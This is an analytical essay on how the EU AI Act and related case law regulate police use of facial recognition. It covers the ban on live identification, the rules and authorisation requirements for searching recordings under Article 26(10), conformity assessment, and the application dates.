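The prohibitions began to apply in February 2025. On 4 February the European Commission issued detailed guidance, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidance treats live RBI by police as generally prohibited, with limited exceptions. This follows the structure of Article 5.

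Article 5(5) now allows member states to adopt "more restrictive laws" on the use of RBI, without limiting this to live use or to police. In *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, EDRi tells campaigners that a state can ban live police RBI completely at any time and extend the ban to private companies. The provision largely removes a concern Lilian Edwards raised about the 2021 proposal, that the Act might prevent countries from protecting people better than EU law does. National laws must still comply with the rest of EU law, but parliaments now have an explicit basis for banning live RBI in shops as well as stations.

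## Identification from recordings: why it was regulated and not banned

Police mostly use facial recognition on recordings, which the ban on live identification does not cover. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, lists 16 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, whose police already search footage after an incident. Austrian police identified 83 suspects in 581 uses of their software.

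Christakis and Becuywe pointed out in 2021 that the Commission's proposal left identification from recordings legal but set the same requirements for the software as for live systems. According to their workshop report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the Commission chose to ban only the use it considered most dangerous and classed all other remote biometric identification as high-risk.

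### Requirements before sale

Under the proposal, a company could sell a high-risk system only if it had done the following:

- assessed the system's risks and reduced them;
- used good data, to limit errors that fall more heavily on some groups;
- made the system keep logs, so that someone could later trace a result;
- documented the system in enough detail for authorities to check it;
- given users clear information;
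- made it possible for people to oversee the system;
- reached a high level of accuracy, robustness and security.

The adopted Act keeps these requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Some workshop participants doubted that anyone could properly test whether systems meet them. One questioned whether any dataset could be free of errors. Others wanted tests in realistic conditions, because the same system performs differently inside a railway station and just outside it, where the light is different. They also regretted that Europe had nothing like the large store of unpublished test data available to evaluators in the United States.

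### Who checks the system

The conformity assessment is the check that a system meets these requirements. Makers of most high-risk systems carry it out themselves, but RBI systems may need to be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to do such checks.

Christakis's texts differ on whether makers of RBI systems can avoid a third-party assessment. The 2021 workshop report says they can if they fully comply with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write to support the law. A footnote in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, his 2024 paper with Karathanasis, says that biometric systems "always" require a third-party assessment. EDRi also tells campaigners that a third party must assess these systems.

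The adopted text supports the 2021 version. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a maker that has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where available, can either check its own system or use a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither standards nor specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part.

For now, though, "always" may be close to the truth, because a maker cannot use the internal route until there are standards to comply with. Workshop participants reported that the Commission expected a broad set of standards within three or four years, so by 2025 at the latest. In July 2026 the EU was still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the rules.

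If a system meant for police does need an outside check, the market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body. The same authority supervises the system once police are using it, so it could later have to find fault with a system it approved.

### The Lyon burglary and the French police file

In 2019 French police identified a burglary suspect in Lyon by running an image through facial recognition software. He challenged the software's use and reliability. The court rejected the challenge, agreeing with the prosecutor that facial recognition had been only one of several tools in the investigation. Lelieur (2024), in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in France*, dates the decision to 31 October 2019.

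In such cases, police search the TAJ, a national file of criminal records that, according to Lelieur, contains 18 million names and 8 million images of faces. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, explains in *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* (2022) that the file covers suspects, whether or not a court convicted them, as well as witnesses and victims. The group asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the provision that allows these searches.

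The group argued that the searches failed the LED's test of strict necessity, which the French version calls "absolute necessity". On 26 April 2022 the court rejected the case. It found the searches proportionate to the aim of fighting crime, and absolutely necessary because the police have millions of photos, too many for officers to compare by eye.

In a commentary for the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, Christakis and Alexandre Lodie connected the ruling with a view of the Italian data protection authority and concluded that states tend to regard identifying an individual after a crime as necessary and proportionate. They thought that the European Data Protection Board and the draft AI Act also seemed to accept such identification, provided national law authorised it and contained adequate safeguards.

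This describes the direction of the law well, but the court's reasoning has an obvious weakness. If the size of a file makes the software necessary, a state can strengthen its case by collecting more photos. The EU's Court of Justice has since asked for a more specific justification when police collect biometric data. EDRi's *Climate justice action repression vs EU data protection law* reports that national law must oblige police to show that collection is strictly necessary, meaning that less intrusive measures would not achieve the same purpose. In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against France in an arrested protester's case, according to La Quadrature du Net's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling*. These cases concern taking photos and fingerprints, so they do not overturn the 2022 ruling on searches. But French police put suspects' photos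 into the TAJ, and stricter rules on collection could limit the photos available to search.

### What Parliament wanted and what the Act requires

In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban post RBI as well as live RBI. Christakis and Karathanasis note that the ban on post RBI had an exception for serious crime, which required prior authorisation. Under this version, police could still have searched recordings for a murderer, but probably not for an ordinary burglar.

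The adopted Act does not ban identification from recordings, but regulates police use of it in the European Commission's *Article 26*, paragraph 10. When police search recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They can ask before the search or up to 48 hours later. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

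Police do not need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption covers the most common kind of search. If a camera filmed an unidentified burglar, police could run a still from the footage against the TAJ without authorisation, so the Act would have changed little about the search in Lyon. Once they had a name, they would need authorisation to look for the same man in a week of footage from the city's stations.

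Article 26(10) also bars police from using post RBI in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine present or foreseeable threat of an offence, or the search for a specific missing person. As with live RBI, police cannot rely solely on a match to make a decision that harms someone.

These conditions are looser than those for live use, as Lazaro Cabrera (2024), in *Pt. 2*, explains. She is a lawyer at CDT Europe, the Brussels branch of an American digital rights organisation. The main differences are:

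| | Live RBI in public | RBI on recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Those in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years | Any offence |
| Looking for a known suspect | Authorisation before use, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Authorisation before use, or a request within 48 hours |
| Looking for a missing person | Authorisation required | The Act requires none |
| Telling regulators | After each use | In annual reports, with records of each use on request |
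| New national law | Required | The Act requires none |

EDRi disagrees on the last point. It argues in its guide that post RBI by police is in effect banned until states update their national laws to meet the Act's conditions. Article 26(10) does not require such an update. The LED does require a legal basis for the searches, but France, for example, already has one.

### Did governments weaken the deal after December 2023?

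Critics say the deal that negotiators announced on 8 December 2023 had stricter rules for recordings than the legal text of 22 December, which the Council drafted under Spain's presidency. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated for her group in Parliament, complains in Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* that the text let police search recordings without court approval. She told the news service Table.Media that it no longer matched the agreement on crucial points (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024)).

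Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, which La Quadrature du Net also published, charges that the deal had limited searches of recordings to serious cross-border crimes, but that governments then pressed Parliament into deleting the limit. The coalition named France as the country reportedly leading the effort. *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, by Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer, also reports that a publicly announced limit to serious offences had disappeared.

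The limit is missing from the adopted text, where Article 26(10) refers only to "a criminal offence". It is harder to establish whether negotiators had agreed on one, because trilogues are closed. The best evidence is EDRi's summary from the time of the deal, which listed a restriction to suspects of serious crime. EDRi wrote it before the alleged deletion, so the charge that an agreed limit was later removed is probably right.

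Hahn's complaint about court approval is only partly true of the final law. Police can identify a suspect for the first time without approval. In other cases, such as searching for a known suspect, they need approval from a court or an administrative authority.

### One minute, one hour, one day

The looser rules apply only if the search is not "real-time", so the length of the delay matters. Suppose a thief steals a phone in a railway station at noon, and a witness recognises him. Police have his photo and want to compare it with every face the station's cameras recorded. Simple theft is not listed in Annex II, so they cannot use real-time RBI to find him.

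If they search the footage at one minute past twelve, the ban almost certainly applies, because a short delay still counts as real-time.

At one o'clock the answer is unclear. The Act distinguishes the two kinds of RBI by a "significant delay" but does not define the term, and Tracol, citing the Commission's guidelines, notes that it must be assessed case by case. If the thief took the first train out, the search is ordinary detective work. If his train is late and he is still on the platform, a match would lead officers straight to him, as a live alert would. A sensible test would therefore be whether police can still act on the match where the camera filmed him, which cannot be reduced to a fixed number of minutes.

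By noon the next day, the search is clearly post RBI. Police can run it if they request authorisation within 48 hours, even though the software would process the same passengers' faces.

CDT Europe called the distinction "arbitrary" in a 2023 briefing for this reason. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* quotes CDT Europe's argument that police could stockpile images of faces from untargeted scanning and identify people later, which would harm human rights just as much. Lazaro Cabrera gives the example of a demonstration, as the EDPB and EDPS did in 2021, and warns that police could delay the comparison to benefit from the looser rules.

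The adopted Act bars untargeted use, which answers part of this objection. Police cannot identify everyone at a peaceful march just to learn who was there. But if someone broke a window, police would have a link to an offence, and the dispute would be about how many faces they needed to search. Article 26(10) limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, but no outside authority checks this in advance for first identifications.

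The best argument for keeping the distinction is based on how police usually work. Tracol explains that live systems read the face of everyone who passes a camera, while searches of recordings focus on one person. In Lyon, the police compared a single suspect with a file and did not need to scan a crowd. A detective searching recordings also has time to look for other evidence before acting on a match, whereas officers who receive a live alert may have only seconds before the person walks away. A complete ban on post RBI would also take away a tool that many police forces already use to solve crimes.

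These are good reasons to treat the search in Lyon more leniently than a live scan, but most of them concern the number of people scanned, so they do not justify leniency for a scan of everyone in yesterday's footage. Tracol himself warns that police could go back to footage of a protest years later, after one of the participants has become a political opponent. In this respect, recordings can be more dangerous than live cameras, because people attending an event cannot know what the authorities will later want to know about it.

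Christakis and his co-authors had already argued in their 2022 mapping reports that the scale of a search often matters more than whether it is live or retrospective. CDT Europe reached a similar view and asked for the ban to target generalised scanning. A rule based on scale would have left the Lyon search legal while treating a search of footage of a crowd recorded the day before like a live search.

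It would also handle quick checks of one person more sensibly. According to Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny*, the investigative outlet Disclose found that French officers were photographing people with police phones during identity checks and comparing the photos with the TAJ. The result is almost immediate, but the officer scans only one face. The AI Act's ban probably doesn't cover such checks, but French law allows only specially authorised officers to use the TAJ, and only during an investigation.

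### When the rules start to apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for RBI and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers both the requirements for makers and the rules for police in Article 26(10). It does not affect the ban on live identification, which already applies.

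Systems already in use have longer to comply. At the 2021 workshop, someone asked whether existing forensic systems would have to pass a conformity assessment. The report's answer was "Clearly the answer is no", unless the systems were substantially changed. But the provision it quoted covered only parts of certain large EU databases, and the answer is no longer correct for national police. Under the amended Article 111, older high-risk systems are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

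The exemption applies to a whole model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before December 2027 can keep selling the same unchanged design without certification. A police force could therefore buy such a system in 2029 and use it for months before the requirements applied. The exemption also covers users, which suggests that forces with exempt systems may not have to follow the 48-hour rule until August 2030. Until then, the LED and national law would govern their searches.
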